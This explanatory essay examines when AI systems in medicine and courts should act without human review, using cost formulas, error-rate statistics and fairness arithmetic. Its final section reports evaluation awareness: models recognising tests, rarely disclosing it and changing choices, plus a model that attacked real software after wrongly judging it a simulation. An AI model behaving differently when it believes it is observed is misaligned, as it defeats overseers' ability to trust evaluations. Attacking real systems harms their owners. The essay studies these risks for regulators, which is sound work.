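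Having a second AI check the cases is not a safe shortcut. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders in one study of a children's decision-support system passed 89–100% of the answers that doctors rated unsafe. The paper also shows how a high agreement rate can hide this. If five notes in 100 are unsafe and the grader misses all five, it can still agree with clinicians on the other 95. The same arithmetic applies to Nolla's 95% pass mark for agreement with physicians. Nolla's accompanying requirement that the system miss none of the warning signs that should stop it is more important.

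### When review is worth its cost

A regulator who knows the error rates still has to decide whether a human should check each case. Let p_A be the error rate of the AI alone, p_R the rate with human review, *h* the average harm of an error and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, the expected harm per case is p_A × *h*. With review, the expected total is p_R × *h* + *c*. So the AI should act alone when

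(p_A − p_R) × *h* < *c*.

The table applies this to some invented figures, in dollars for simplicity.

| Decision | p_A | p_R | *h* | *c* | Harm that review prevents, per case | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an acne cream | 4% | 2% | $50 | $5 | $1 | AI alone |
| Renewing lisinopril, serious errors only | 0.1% | 0.04% | $60,000 | $5 | $36 | Review |
| The same, with a better AI | 0.01% | 0.004% | $60,000 | $5 | $3.60 | AI alone |
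| Deciding a $650 deposit claim | 5% | 4% | $650 | $50 | $6.50 | AI alone |
| Sending a burglar to prison | 5% | 4% | $200,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Review |

In the lisinopril example, letting the AI act alone becomes justified at a rate somewhere between 1 serious error in 1,000 cases and 1 in 10,000. A trial of 250 cases without a serious error can't show whether the AI's error rate is that low. A cautious regulator would put the upper limit of 1.2% into the formula, which would make review worth up to $432 a case if doctors caught 60% of the errors.

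Mistakes that people can quickly undo have a smaller *h*. The wrong acne cream may irritate a patient's face and require buying a second tube. For a prescription renewal, a prompt check afterwards can therefore be almost as good as approval beforehand, but no later check can give a prisoner back a year spent in prison.

Averages can mislead when a few errors are much worse than the rest. If 999 errors in 1,000 are nuisances costing $20 and one is a death, which the regulator values at $10 million, the average harm is about $10,000 per error. Anyone who left out the death because it hadn't happened yet would put *h* at $20 and remove the doctor. Calculating needless delays and missed dangers separately is also safer.

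The harm caused by waiting for review counts toward *c*. For example, a patient may run out of pills because a doctor takes a week to approve a renewal.

The formula also shows why abstention is valuable. In the system B example, each error costs $200, and the doctor corrects 60% of errors without introducing new ones. Reviewing a renewal prevents about $49 of harm if B's confidence was 59%, but only $1.20 if it was 99%. At $5 a review, the doctor should review only the first kind.

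The formula leaves out a good deal. The clinic pays for the review and the patient suffers the error, so a clinic that sets *h* itself will tend to set it low. The formula favours AI for the deposit claim only because the sum is small, though $650 may be a month's food to the tenant. It also omits any right to a human decision, the need for someone to answer for mistakes, and the need for doctors to keep in practice. It treats errors as separate, but one fault in a widely used model could injure thousands of people in the same week.

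### The right comparison

The formula compares AI alone with AI under human review, but many people can't get a doctor or lawyer. Volokh would compare AI with the average person it would replace. That standard rises with the job, so an AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges. Bergman and his co-authors also set the standard at the middle of the human range. Requiring AI to beat the best professional would protect people who now see the best, at the expense of those who see the worst or nobody.

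The case for giving AI more authority depends on the care a patient would otherwise receive. At a teaching hospital, that may be a good specialist who also uses AI, which is hard to beat. Elsewhere, it may be a three-month wait. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short between 13,500 and 86,000 doctors by 2036. Bergman argues that AI must handle some care alone because helping existing doctors work faster can't close a gap of tens of thousands. But the country has roughly a million doctors, so saving each of them a tenth of their time would be equivalent to adding about 100,000 doctors. Those hours would mostly be in cities that already have doctors, however, so his argument is stronger for rural clinics.

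Courts have a similar problem. India's courts had more than 50 million pending cases in 2025, and the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had nearly 80,000. The lawyer Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, expects pressure like this to make AI-drafted rulings almost impossible for judges to resist. A backlog doesn't make those rulings any better, but it does change what a litigant has to lose. A tenant waiting for her deposit may lose more from the delay than from a slightly worse decision. A defendant facing prison usually has more to lose from a mistake, though one held in jail before trial also suffers from the wait.

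*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes places where patients often have no alternative to AI. In Tanzania, software called CAD4TB looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in clinics that have no radiologist. In an early study, if one person with the disease and one without it were picked at random, the software would have given the sick person the higher score about 84% of the time. That is well short of perfect, but using the software is much better than leaving the X-rays unread.

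The software can still do harm, because someone wrongly cleared may go home and infect their family. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. They want human override to be a structural requirement. A clinic without a radiologist can't offer that on the spot, but a radiologist elsewhere could read the X-rays that patients or nurses question. The lack of an alternative justifies accepting a less accurate system, but patients should still be told about the software and its error rate.

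A shortage can also continue after its original causes are gone if a government trains fewer radiologists because the software is available. The software will then be compared with no help at all indefinitely. A licence that expires every year or two would at least make someone check whether that is still the right comparison.

### Groups, appeals and withdrawal

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate among a minority. Suppose 90% of patients speak English well. If an AI is wrong for 1% of them and 11% of the rest, its overall error rate is only 2%. Testing must therefore include enough people from each group. By the rule of three, showing that serious errors affect less than 1% of a group takes 300 cases from that group with no serious errors. If the group makes up a tenth of patients, a trial that doesn't deliberately recruit its members needs 3,000 patients.

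In law, treating groups equally can mean incompatible things. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the defendants a tool calls high-risk go on to reoffend, as do 20% of those it calls low-risk. The tool is calibrated for both groups. Suppose also that it calls 75 of 100 people high-risk in the first group and 25 of 100 in the second. Of those who would not have reoffended, it has wrongly labelled 30 out of 50 in the first group (60%) and 10 out of 70 in the second (14%). Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved in 2016 that this conflict is unavoidable unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Better AI can shrink the gap, but somebody has to decide beforehand which kind of equality matters more, and a court should not leave that decision to the developer.

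People also need a way to appeal to a human with real authority, but few will complain when an AI wrongly approves a request. The woman who got her lisinopril had no reason to appeal, because she had been given what she asked for. Somebody must therefore also check a random sample of the cases nobody has questioned.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for withdrawing a system before it goes live. These conditions are hard to set because even an acceptable system will sometimes make more errors than usual by chance. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 1 serious error in 10,000 cases. If it suspends the AI after two errors in 10,000 cases, it will suspend a system with exactly that error rate about a quarter of the time. If it waits for four, it will suspend such a system only about 2% of the time, but it will fail to catch a system with five times that error rate about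 a quarter of the time. Where an error can kill, the regulator should probably accept the false alarms, investigate after the first error, and restore the AI's authority if it finds no underlying fault.

Withdrawing an AI's authority works only if someone can take over its work. A clinic that has dismissed its doctors can't quickly return to full human review, and a regulator who knows this will hesitate to suspend the AI. Any clinic that gives AI a leading role should therefore be able to show that it could manage without the AI.

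### Why test scores may mislead

Even a large and fair test may overstate how well AI will perform in use. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 simple questions in sets of four close variants. One question was how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each.

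| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries at a set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 98% chance on each try would get 16 in a row right only 72% of the time. The study also doesn't show that people are more reliable. The volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but the researchers didn't ask them the same thing 16 times. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already failed.

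Still, two of the findings matter for law and medicine. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. This is the same kind of error as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but on questions most people find easy. Different models also often failed the same question. For example, 15 of the 18 failed one variant, although they rarely failed the other three in its set. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first. Before trusting an AI with real cases, a court or clinic could rerun each test case several times with irrelevant details altered and count every change of answer as a failure.

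Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2015 regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers designed those cars to cheat, whereas AI models seem to have learned to recognise tests during training. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could identify a test 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

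Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether such choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

A model can also make the opposite mistake of treating a real situation as a simulation. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

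All this evidence comes from tests of general models, and many of those tests were about security. None of it shows an AI prescribing more carefully in an examination than for a real patient. But a regulator can't rule that out with an examination the AI may recognise. Supervised work with real patients, as in the first phase of Utah's pilots, is a better test, provided nothing in the AI's instructions reveals whether a doctor will check the result. If the developer changes those instructions when supervision ends, the supervised cases no longer show how the AI will behave unsupervised.
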